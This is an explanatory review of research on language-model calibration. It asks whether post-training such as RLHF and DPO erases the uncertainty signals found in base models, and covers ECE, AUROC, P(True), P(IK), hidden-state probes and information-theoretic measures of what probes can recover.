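# Does RLHF erase the internal uncertainty signals of pretrained language models?

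## Training stages and the ways a model can show uncertainty

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers build assistants such as ChatGPT in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, which produces a base model. Post-training then makes the base model answer questions and follow instructions, partly by using judgments about which of two answers is better. The best-known method that uses such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Base models contain considerable information about how likely their answers are to be right, and researchers disagree about what happens to this information after post-training.

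Much of the discussion goes back to two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report compared the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI sorted the probabilities that each version gave to the options A, B, C and D into bins, and checked how often the options in each bin were correct. The average gap between the probability and the share of correct options was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained version. The two versions did equally well on multiple-choice questions across the exams that OpenAI tried, so the post-trained version's probabilities had become worse even though it seemed to have lost no knowledge.

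Developers have published little comparable to GPT-4's calibration plots for newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the later evidence comes from open models, which show the same pattern, often more severely. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured a calibration gap of 0.018 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.262 in the post-trained version.

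### How a model arrives at a probability

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its network has several dozen layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token in the text so far. The hidden state at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions but not later ones, and the next token comes from the state at the last position after the final layer (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). Researchers with access to the model's weights can record any of these states, or replace it and observe the effect.

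The last step turns the final hidden state into probabilities. An output layer computes one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) includes a prompt with the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" The right answer is Thomas Jefferson. In a simplified example, the first word of the answer has only four candidate tokens: "Thomas", with a logit of 2, and "John", "James" and "George", with a logit of 1 each. Softmax gives "Thomas" 48% and each of the others about 17%. Doubling all four logits raises "Thomas" to 71% and lowers the others to just under 10% each. The ranking stays the same, but the model looks far more confident. Anyone running a model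 can produce this effect deliberately by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the corpus. This objective penalizes probabilities that are too high as well as ones that are too low, which is one reason base models tend to be calibrated.

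Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but now from example conversations with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this stage for InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for the field. A team of 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts.

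RLHF in the strict sense adds two more steps. First, labelers compare several answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those comparisons. It outputs a score r for each answer. The usual assumption is that the chance of a labeler preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r(answer 1) − r(answer 2))

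Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Next, the language model generates answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the model's weights so that its answers score higher. To keep the model close to the SFT model it started from, the algorithm maximizes the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model. Ouyang's team used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, in which all of the feedback came from the reward model.

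This is a cumbersome procedure, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around most of it. The maximization problem above has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where π_ref is the SFT model. Solving that for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant for the prompt

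where π is the model in training. A comparison between two answers to one prompt subtracts one reward from the other, so the constant cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities from the two language models. Developers can therefore skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and minimize a simple loss over the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) )

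Each update of direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the model a fixed reward when a program confirms that its output is correct, and nothing otherwise. It doesn't use preferences. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. The method works for mathematics problems with a known answer and for instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs, but not for questions of taste.

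Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base models and runs SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same recipe for OLMo 2, a family of fully open models. According to Huang and colleagues, DPO with its variants and RLVR have largely displaced PPO-based RLHF. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 also used synthetic preference data, with language models replacing human labelers. In debates about uncertainty, "RLHF" therefore often means preference training in general, and the model in question may have been trained without a reward model or human judges. GPT-4 is an exception, since OpenAI labels the second plot "ppo".

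Comparing only a base model and a finished assistant can't show which training stage caused a change. The open families make it possible to compare stages because their developers released a checkpoint after each one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all from one base model. Six of them, the RL-Zero models, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO, so the effect of reinforcement learning by itself can be seen fairly cleanly.

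### Five places to look for uncertainty

Suppose a model has just answered "Thomas Jefferson". There are at least five ways to assess how sure it is, and they can give different results for the same model.

**Token confidence** is the probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. If "Thomas" had 48% and "Jefferson", given "Thomas", had 99%, the whole answer has a probability of 0.48 × 0.99, or about 0.48. Long answers get tiny probabilities because more factors are multiplied, so researchers often take the geometric mean per token, which is 0.69 here. Both numbers measure confidence in one phrasing rather than in the answer itself. "Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson" are the same answer, but the model's probability is split between them. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, which explains much of their popularity in this field. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025),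 in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tell the model to reply with a single letter and then divide the probability of that letter by the total for A, B, C and D.

**Sample agreement** measures how often a model repeats an answer across several attempts, without using token probabilities. The prompt from Kadavath and colleagues lists five attempts at the question: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson, George Washington. Two of the five are Jefferson, so agreement on that answer is 40%.

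A more refined version is semantic entropy, which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes as sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy over the groups. A separate model checks whether two answers imply each other, so that "Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson" end up in the same group. In the simplest case, the share of samples in a group serves as its probability p, and the entropy is −Σ p log p. The five attempts form one group with a share of 0.4 and three with 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.33. Five identical answers would give 0, and five different ones 1.61. A model that wrongly answers "James Monroe" every time also scores 0, because semantic entropy measures only how consistent the answers are.

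Kadavath's team also introduced **P(True)**. The researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and records the probability the model assigns to "(A)". The prompt can also include other sampled answers for comparison, such as the five names above. The proposed answer in that example is James Monroe, which is wrong, so P(True) should be low if it is a useful signal. P(True) is still a token probability, but the token refers to whether the answer is correct, so the many ways of phrasing an answer no longer matter.

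**Stated confidence** is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, whether a number or a phrase like "I'm fairly sure". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a typical prompt for a best guess and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. The model might reply "Thomas Jefferson, 95%". Those digits come out of the softmax like any other tokens, and nothing in the architecture ties them to the 48% on "Thomas" or to the two votes out of five. With this prompt, models from several families regularly gave high scores to wrong answers. When they declined to answer, their scores fell to nearly zero, which adds little to the refusal.

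A **probe** reads a model's hidden states instead of its output. The researcher collects hidden states from many questions, for instance at the last token of each answer, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits a small classifier to tell them apart. A linear probe scores a hidden state h as σ(w·h + b), with weights w and an offset b learned from the marked examples. For the state at "Jefferson", it might return 0.8. Probes are useful because they can pick up information that never reaches the text, but this is also the main reason for caution. The researcher supplied the correct labels during fitting, and a high score doesn't show that the model itself uses the information.

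Gaps between these signals can be very large. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the stated confidence of models without special training had almost no relation to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After fine-tuning, confidence read out with a linear probe had a correlation of 0.73. Both the training and the readout changed between the two measurements, so the original models may not have contained that much information about their accuracy. But the gap does show that one can infer little about a model from the percentages it writes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that in ordinary use, people see only the generated text.

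### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties of any uncertainty signal. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a signal is well calibrated, 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its scale.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

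ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. Laubrock notes that a general bias toward one response can't cause this, because it shifts every case alike.

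If a model gives ten answers, six right with a confidence of 0.99 each and four wrong with 0.95 each, its AUROC is 1.0 because every right answer outranks every wrong one. But its average confidence is 0.974 and its accuracy is 0.6, so with all ten answers in a single bin its ECE is 0.374, which is very poor. A user who sees 95% on a wrong answer is badly misled, though an engineer who knows the pattern can catch every error by setting a threshold at 0.97.

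If all ten answers instead have a confidence of 0.6, ECE falls to zero and AUROC to 0.5. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and lower is better. It comes to 0.36 for the first set and 0.24 for the second, so the second set scores better even though its confidences carry no information about which answers are wrong.

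ECE also depends on how the probabilities are binned. The first set scores 0.386 instead of 0.374 if the 0.99s and the 0.95s go in separate bins. Which probabilities are included makes a bigger difference. Many papers count only the model's top answer, while OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 include all four options. Suppose a model always gives 0.97 to one option and 0.01 to each of the other three, and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0.37 if only top answers are counted, but 0.185 if every option is, because most of the entries are then low probabilities, which have a smaller gap between probability and accuracy. The 0.074 for post-trained GPT-4 is therefore not directly comparable to the 0.262 for Llama 3.1.

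More importantly, OpenAI printed an ECE on each plot but no AUROC. A tenfold rise in calibration error could occur if post-training had scrambled the model's signal of which answers were doubtful, but also if it had multiplied all the logits by some constant and left the ranking of the options on each question unchanged.

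## What pretrained models know about their own uncertainty

Post-training can erase an uncertainty signal only if the base model had one. There are theoretical reasons to expect such a signal, and most experiments have found it. It is strongest for short-answer questions and weaker for multi-step mathematics.

### Why next-token training should produce calibration

Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the corpus. Suppose "Jefferson" is the next word in 60% of passages of a certain kind, and the model gives it a probability of p. For the distinction between "Jefferson" and everything else, the average loss is

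loss(p) = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, the expected loss is 0.696 at p = 0.7 and reaches its minimum of 0.673 at p = 0.6. So a model that is 70% confident but only 60% accurate could lower its loss by becoming less confident. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Some reasonable-looking scores don't encourage this. If the model earned one point for each correct answer and nothing otherwise, it would do best by giving its most likely answer every time.

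Image classifiers minimize the same loss as language models but are sometimes severely overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to when developers stop training. Developers of classifiers care mostly about the error rate and often continue after the loss on new images has started to rise, while developers of language models closely watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

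Calibrated next-token probabilities are directly useful for multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on several large sets of these questions. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the 52B model seemed biased against choosing it. An RLHF-trained version looked very poorly calibrated until the team raised the temperature to 2.5.

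### From tokens to meanings

It is less obvious that calibration should carry over to free-form answers, because nothing in the loss refers to what an answer means. Nakkiran and colleagues start by turning the language model into a classifier. A function B sorts every possible answer into groups with the same meaning, as in semantic entropy. For a question x, the probability of a group k is the total for all the answers z in it:

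π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over the answers z with B(z) = k

The model's semantic confidence is the probability of its largest group. The model is calibrated in this sense if, among questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, the largest group is correct 70% of the time.

Suppose the model is right only 60% of the time when the largest group has 70% of the probability. It could then lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every answer in that group by 0.64 in those cases and rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one, which reduces the group's share from 70% to 60%. Theorem 7 in the paper generalizes this example. A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if its loss can't be lowered by any rule that multiplies the probabilities in the largest group by a factor that depends only on the semantic confidence.

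Writing the factor as e^τ shows why. Take all the questions with the same semantic confidence. At τ = 0, where the rule changes nothing, the slope of the average loss is

slope = semantic confidence − accuracy

If the two differ, a small change in τ in one direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and this is the minimum because the loss is convex in τ. The paper gives a full proof for any model and any way of grouping the answers.

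Theorem 7 doesn't show that any actual model is calibrated, since a model might never learn the correction. The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. Nakkiran's team assume that if a correction would lower the loss and the network could easily learn it, the network has already done so during pretraining. They support this with an earlier theorem by Błasiok and colleagues about training slightly larger networks, which is similar but weaker. The assumption is fairly modest because it allows a model to be far from optimal in ways that are hard to learn.

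Is the correction easy to learn, though? A language model can't adjust a whole answer at once, only one token at a time. To make a group of answers less likely by a factor f, it has to reweight each possible next token:

new p(token) ∝ old p(token) × (1 + (f − 1) × g)

Here g is the chance that an answer continuing with this token ends up in the largest group. If that group is Jefferson and f is 0.64, the token "Jefferson" falls to 0.64 of its old weight, while "Adams" keeps its full weight. If answers that start with "It" lead to Jefferson 70% of the time, the token "It" falls to 0.75 of its old weight.

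The model therefore needs an estimate of g at every token. It also needs an estimate of its overall confidence before the first token, because f depends on that confidence. Theorem 10 proves that a small circuit on top of the network could compute the corrected probabilities from these estimates, but it does not prove that training would produce such a circuit.

Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can estimate in advance how its own answers will be distributed, though they label this prediction heuristic. The model doesn't have to identify the correct answer, so researchers can check this condition without an answer key. The questions should also resemble the pretraining data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Even there, the largest models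 Kadavath and colleagues tested were well calibrated when they could see the answer options.

### Agreement between samples in base models

Nakkiran's team tested the prediction on four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA (harder factual questions), GSM8K (school-level word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics). They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the semantic confidence. The base models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

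When the base models answered with a word or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated. Calibration did not visibly depend on accuracy or, unlike in the earlier multiple-choice results, on model size. A weak model can be well calibrated because, although it gets more questions wrong, its samples also disagree more. Calibration across a range of confidences also implies some discrimination, because answers with 90% agreement must be right more often than answers with 40%. Many of the post-trained models in the study were overconfident, which is compatible with the theory because the theory covers only cross-entropy training.

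Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, made base models underconfident on both mathematics datasets. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but too few samples gave it. If 30 of 50 samples reach the right answer and the other 20 contain assorted mistakes, the semantic confidence is only 60%, even though the most common answer is right. Base models were calibrated on the same datasets when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics itself isn't the cause. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the miscalibration arises because a model can't predict its final answer before reasoning through the problem.

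To test this, they trained a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each combination of five Qwen2.5 base models and three answer styles. Each adapter had to predict the distribution of the model's final answers on GSM8K from the question alone. Where an adapter predicted badly, the original model was also poorly calibrated. But the bad cases were the chain-of-thought runs, plus the smallest model answering in sentences, so the correlation across these 15 combinations mostly reflects a single difference between prompts. It would be more convincing if it also held among models answering in the same style.

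### Can a base model assess its own answers?

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether models can make judgments about themselves, which sample agreement doesn't require. They used P(True) and introduced a related measure, P(IK). P(True) mostly stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated without worked examples, but it was reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples in the prompt. Answers to which the 52B model gave a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general.

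Showing the model five of its own samples improved P(True) further on questions with short answers, but less on code and word problems. Part of this gain may come from agreement among the samples, since the model can see how often the proposed answer appears among the five.

P(IK), the probability that "I know", refers to a question for which the model hasn't yet proposed an answer. The team sampled 30 answers to each question, added an extra output to the network, and trained it to predict the share of correct ones. They did this once with trivia questions alone and once with four kinds of task. The 52B model reached these AUROCs on new questions:

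| Test questions | Training on trivia only | Training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

GSM8K wasn't part of the training in either case. P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training questions had come without articles. Calibration was often poor on unfamiliar tasks. The training updated the whole network, not just the added output, so the high AUROCs show what a base model can learn about itself with some training, rather than what it contained beforehand.

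Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* that much of the ability exists before any such training. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base a few examples, then had it answer open-ended prompts and predict the scores from 0 to 9 that a judge model, GPT-5.4, would give each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On HelpSteer2, a set of prompts for this kind of rating, the judge's score was among the base model's five likeliest digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five digits picked at random. The paper's main measure, (1 − average error / 9)², was 0.63 on HelpSteer2, equivalent to an average error of about two points. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.70 on three other benchmarks. Llama-3-8B-Base did worse, with 0.50 on HelpSteer2 and as little as 0.37 elsewhere.

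These figures are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues note that most of the judge's scores fall in the middle of the range, so a model that always guessed middle digits could beat the random baseline without evaluating the answer. The base model did do worst on very high and very low scores. A constant guess would be a more informative baseline than random digits. The judge's scores also cover much more than correctness, so predicting them is only loosely related to factual uncertainty.

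### Confidence in the hidden states

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the uncertainty signal inside a base model without changing the model. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Base questions that didn't mention confidence and sampled 50 answers to each. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered, and trained a linear probe (a ridge regression, which keeps the weights small) to predict the share of correct answers from that state.

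At layer 21, the probe's output correlated with the share of correct answers at 0.80. Its average outputs for right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If both sets of outputs were normally distributed with equal variance, this would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91. On held-out questions, probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy.

This is roughly what we would expect if base models can anticipate their own answers before the first word, as the theory of semantic calibration requires. But the theory concerns which answers the model will give, while the probe predicts whether they will be right. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has accurate information about its reliability that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

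A probe can show that a network contains information, but not where that information comes from. The network might have a separate mechanism for estimating confidence, or confidence might be a by-product of recalling the fact. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested these possibilities on eight models, including the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. They fitted a linear P(IK) probe to each model's last layer, this time leaving the model unchanged.

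Their main method was causal tracing. For a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", they replaced the input for the name with zeros to remove the information the model needed. They then restored the original hidden state at one location at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct answer and the probe's output recovered. If the same components produce the answer and the confidence, restoring a location should bring both back by the same fraction. In most cases, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variance. When they switched off whole attention or feed-forward layers, the median variance explained was only 33%, but the match was significantly better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

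The causal tracing excluded questions where the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5% or less. These include questions the model answered confidently but wrongly, where a good uncertainty signal would be most valuable. For some of these confident errors, the probe seemed to follow the model's wrong answer. Still, the results make a separate confidence mechanism look unlikely, at least for factual recall. If confidence comes from the recall process, post-training that leaves recall intact probably won't remove the source of the signal, though it could change how the model uses the signal.

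### A negative result on a small model

*Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) found no useful uncertainty signal in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B. Across 2,000 GSM8K samples, the probability of the model's top token correlated with correctness at 0.035 (p = 0.114). The sample was large enough that a true correlation much above 0.08 would be surprising. Cataneo concludes that models of this size need external checks on their answers.

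This finding is limited to the top token's probability, which on a word problem can depend on phrasing or on an intermediate step. Cataneo didn't test whether repeated answers agreed, or fit a probe to the hidden states. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration on GSM8K in other base models of about this size, but they grouped samples by meaning, and the result held only without chain-of-thought. P(IK) was also much less accurate on GSM8K than on trivia. The negative result therefore fits a wider pattern in which uncertainty is harder to measure when the answer depends on several steps.

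### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

Another, more basic doubt about the positive results is that a probe could predict correctness fairly well by detecting difficult questions, without any information about what this particular model knows. Most models get obscure trivia and long calculations wrong, and the wording of a question often indicates how hard it is.

Kadavath and colleagues raised this problem themselves and tested it on two 12B models with different pretraining data. They looked at the trivia questions that only one of the two models got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model B got right. For model B, the corresponding averages were 48% and 41%. So some of the signal was specific to the model, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

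Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made a similar comparison with three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They predicted whether each model would answer correctly from its own hidden states and from those of another model reading the same question. On the full test sets, the other model's states usually worked about as well, partly because any two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On questions where only one of the two succeeded, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics.

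*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 72B predicted the correctness of Llama 3 70B's answers better than Llama did. Qwen had an unfair advantage because it knew more of the answers, but a version of the test that hid Llama's responses also showed little sign of special self-knowledge.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes such a test on models that run the text through the same layers several times. On a logic task, hidden states still predicted which answers were correct. In one of the models, Ouro, the prompt alone predicted little beyond difficulty, but the first tokens of reasoning predicted more. That fits the chain-of-thought results, since the outcome of reasoning is hard to predict before it begins.

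Even a signal that is specific to the model may not show whether an answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, constructed cases where the model misjudged whether an answer was correct. Probes often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. This matters less for the question of erasure, because a signal that follows the model's own judgment still carries information about the model's uncertainty, though it will miss confident mistakes.

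Only the comparisons on the two 12B models measure base models directly. Still, the comparisons make probe results harder to use as evidence about erasure, because a probe that detects only question difficulty could work equally well before and after post-training, even if all the model-specific information had disappeared. Sample agreement is less exposed to this problem because it is computed from the model's own answers, without fitting anything to a list of correct ones.

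## What it would mean to erase an uncertainty signal

At least four different changes can make a model look overconfident, and only one of them erases its internal uncertainty signal. The GPT-4 plots alone therefore don't show that RLHF erased that signal.

### Four changes that look like overconfidence

The mildest change is rescaling, which changes the confidence numbers but keeps answers in the same order of confidence. An engineer can undo it by using questions with known answers to fit a simple correction, such as a higher temperature.

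A model can also lose the ranking only in its output. If it gives 99.9% probability to nearly every token it writes, its token probabilities reveal little about which answers are wrong, and repeated samples almost always agree. A probe on the hidden states might still separate right answers from wrong ones.

Disconnection is a mismatch between the confidence encoded in a model's hidden states and the confidence it expresses in words. For example, the model might write that it is certain of an answer while a probe of its hidden states gives that answer a 40% chance of being right. Post-training doesn't always cause this mismatch, since Miao and Ungar found one in a base model.

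Erasure means that no modest probe can recover the signal at any layer. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as modest.

| Change | Does token confidence rank answers? | Does stated confidence rank them? | Does a probe rank them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Yes | Either | Yes |
| Loss at the output | No | Either | Yes |
| Disconnection | Either | No | Yes |
| Erasure | No | No | No |

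Disconnection can occur together with rescaling or with loss at the output. If the signal is erased from the hidden states, the outputs lose it too, because the model computes both its token probabilities and its words from those states. But the outputs can also lose a signal that the hidden states still carry, so only experiments on the hidden states can establish erasure.

Tripling all of a model's logits is a simple example of rescaling. On yes/no questions, a probability of 60% becomes 77%, 80% becomes 98.5%, and 90% becomes 99.9%. The ranking of answers by probability doesn't change, and dividing the logits by a temperature of 3 restores the original probabilities.

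With more than two options, even this harmless change can reorder the questions by confidence. Suppose a model gives the options 50%, 45%, 3% and 2% on one question, and 45%, 19%, 18% and 18% on another. Tripling the logits raises the top answer to 58% on the first question, where the runner-up is close, but to 83% on the second. The model now appears more confident on the second question than on the first. An AUROC based on the top answers could therefore fall even though the model has lost nothing, so researchers need to try several temperatures before concluding that the ranking is gone.

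The tripling degrades sample agreement more. If a researcher draws 50 samples from the tripled model, all 50 will agree 46% of the time on the question that started at 80%, and 93% of the time on the one that started at 90%. Both questions will often show perfect agreement, even though they are still easy to tell apart by their logits.

### When the probability of an answer is not a belief

Suppose a model always gives the more likely answer, "yes" or "no". If its evidence makes "yes" 80% likely, it says "yes" every time. The probability of its output is then 100%, so it looks overconfident on a calibration plot. If 75% of its answers are right, its ECE is 0.25 and its AUROC is 0.5.

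The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a forum discussion of GPT-4 that we should expect roughly this from RLHF. A base model predicts what text comes next, so with a suitable prompt, the probability it gives each answer is also an estimate of how likely that answer is to be correct. An RLHF model instead picks the response that people will rate highly. If there is an 80% chance that the answer is A, users want to hear "A", or better still "probably A", rather than "B" one time in five. So the model should put all its probability on the best response, and its probability of saying "A" is no longer its probability that "A" is correct.

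Laird, who blogs about forecasting, credits Christiano's comments with clearing up confusion about the GPT-4 plots, and adds an example. A chatbot asked how likely a human is to set foot on Mars by 2030 might have an 80% probability of replying "90%". Only the 90% is a forecast about Mars, since the 80% is the probability that the chatbot gives that reply.

I find no conflict between this argument and a rise in ECE, but it doesn't account for the whole GPT-4 plot.

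A model that always chose the most likely option would give every option a probability of 0 or 1. Post-trained GPT-4 still gave many probabilities in between, and they were much better calibrated from 10% to 40% than from 60% to 90%. The KL penalty, which keeps an RLHF model close to its starting point, could explain why the probabilities moved only part of the way toward 0 and 1, but not why calibration was so much worse in the higher range.

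Even if Christiano is right, users lose a confidence estimate they could have used. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter issue *AI 4 introducing GPT 4* (2023), imagined an interface that colors each claim by the model's confidence and shows the exact figure when the user right-clicks. The base model's calibrated probabilities might have supported this, but the probabilities of a model that always picks the likelier answer can't. As a workaround, Mowshowitz suggested having the RLHF model propose answers and the base model estimate how likely each one is to be right. This requires access to the base model, and it measures the base model's uncertainty rather than the assistant's.

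The two positions are compatible, since Christiano is discussing what the plot is evidence of and Mowshowitz is discussing what users can get from the model. Neither position establishes whether the 80% is still represented somewhere in the network. To choose between "yes" and "no", a model only has to compute which is more likely, not by how much. It might still compute the difference and discard it at the last step, or it might no longer compute it. We need a way to measure the information in the hidden states to determine which happens.

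### Why Shannon information can't settle the matter

The standard measure is Shannon's mutual information. If Y is whether the answer is right and Z is the hidden state, then

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, or how uncertain an observer is before seeing anything. H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty left once the observer knows Z. This observer has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how Z relates to Y.

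That makes the measure useless here, because the base model and the post-trained model compute their hidden states from the same question. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem for BERT, an earlier language model. Processing a sentence can't add information about any property of it, a result known as the data processing inequality. If every sentence produces different hidden states, processing can't remove any either, because the states identify the sentence. The hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does.

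Pimentel's team assumed that different sentences produce different states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for the kind of transformer behind today's language models. With probability one, different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last token, and this remains true after training by gradient descent. They also compared the states for 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model they tested. Their algorithm reconstructed the exact text of 100 prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small.

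The proof covers gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, so it doesn't strictly apply to reinforcement learning. But the search included Phi-4-mini-instruct, a post-trained model. So RLHF almost certainly can't erase, in Shannon's sense, any information that the question determines. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that probes don't fail because information is missing.

The theorem also holds before any training. A network with random weights, which can't answer any questions, contains as much Shannon information about which questions a trained model will get right as the trained model does. No one would say that the random network has a sense of its own uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues inferred that probing may not be well grounded until someone defines what it means for information to be easy to extract. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead concludes from the same inequality that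 probing was never meant to estimate mutual information.

### Information that a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a better measure. Their motivating example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but someone who can't break the code learns almost nothing from them. Xu's team therefore measure information relative to a set V of allowed predictors:

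I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

Here X is the hidden state and Y is whether the answer is right. V, the predictive family, is the set of probes the researcher allows, such as all linear probes. Each probe f takes a hidden state x and returns a probability for each outcome, and f[x](y) is the probability it gave to the actual outcome y. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any allowed probe can reach. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for probes that receive an empty input, ∅, and so must give the same probabilities every time. Xu and colleagues also require that every probe in the family can be replaced by one that ignores its input, which ensures that usable information is never negative.

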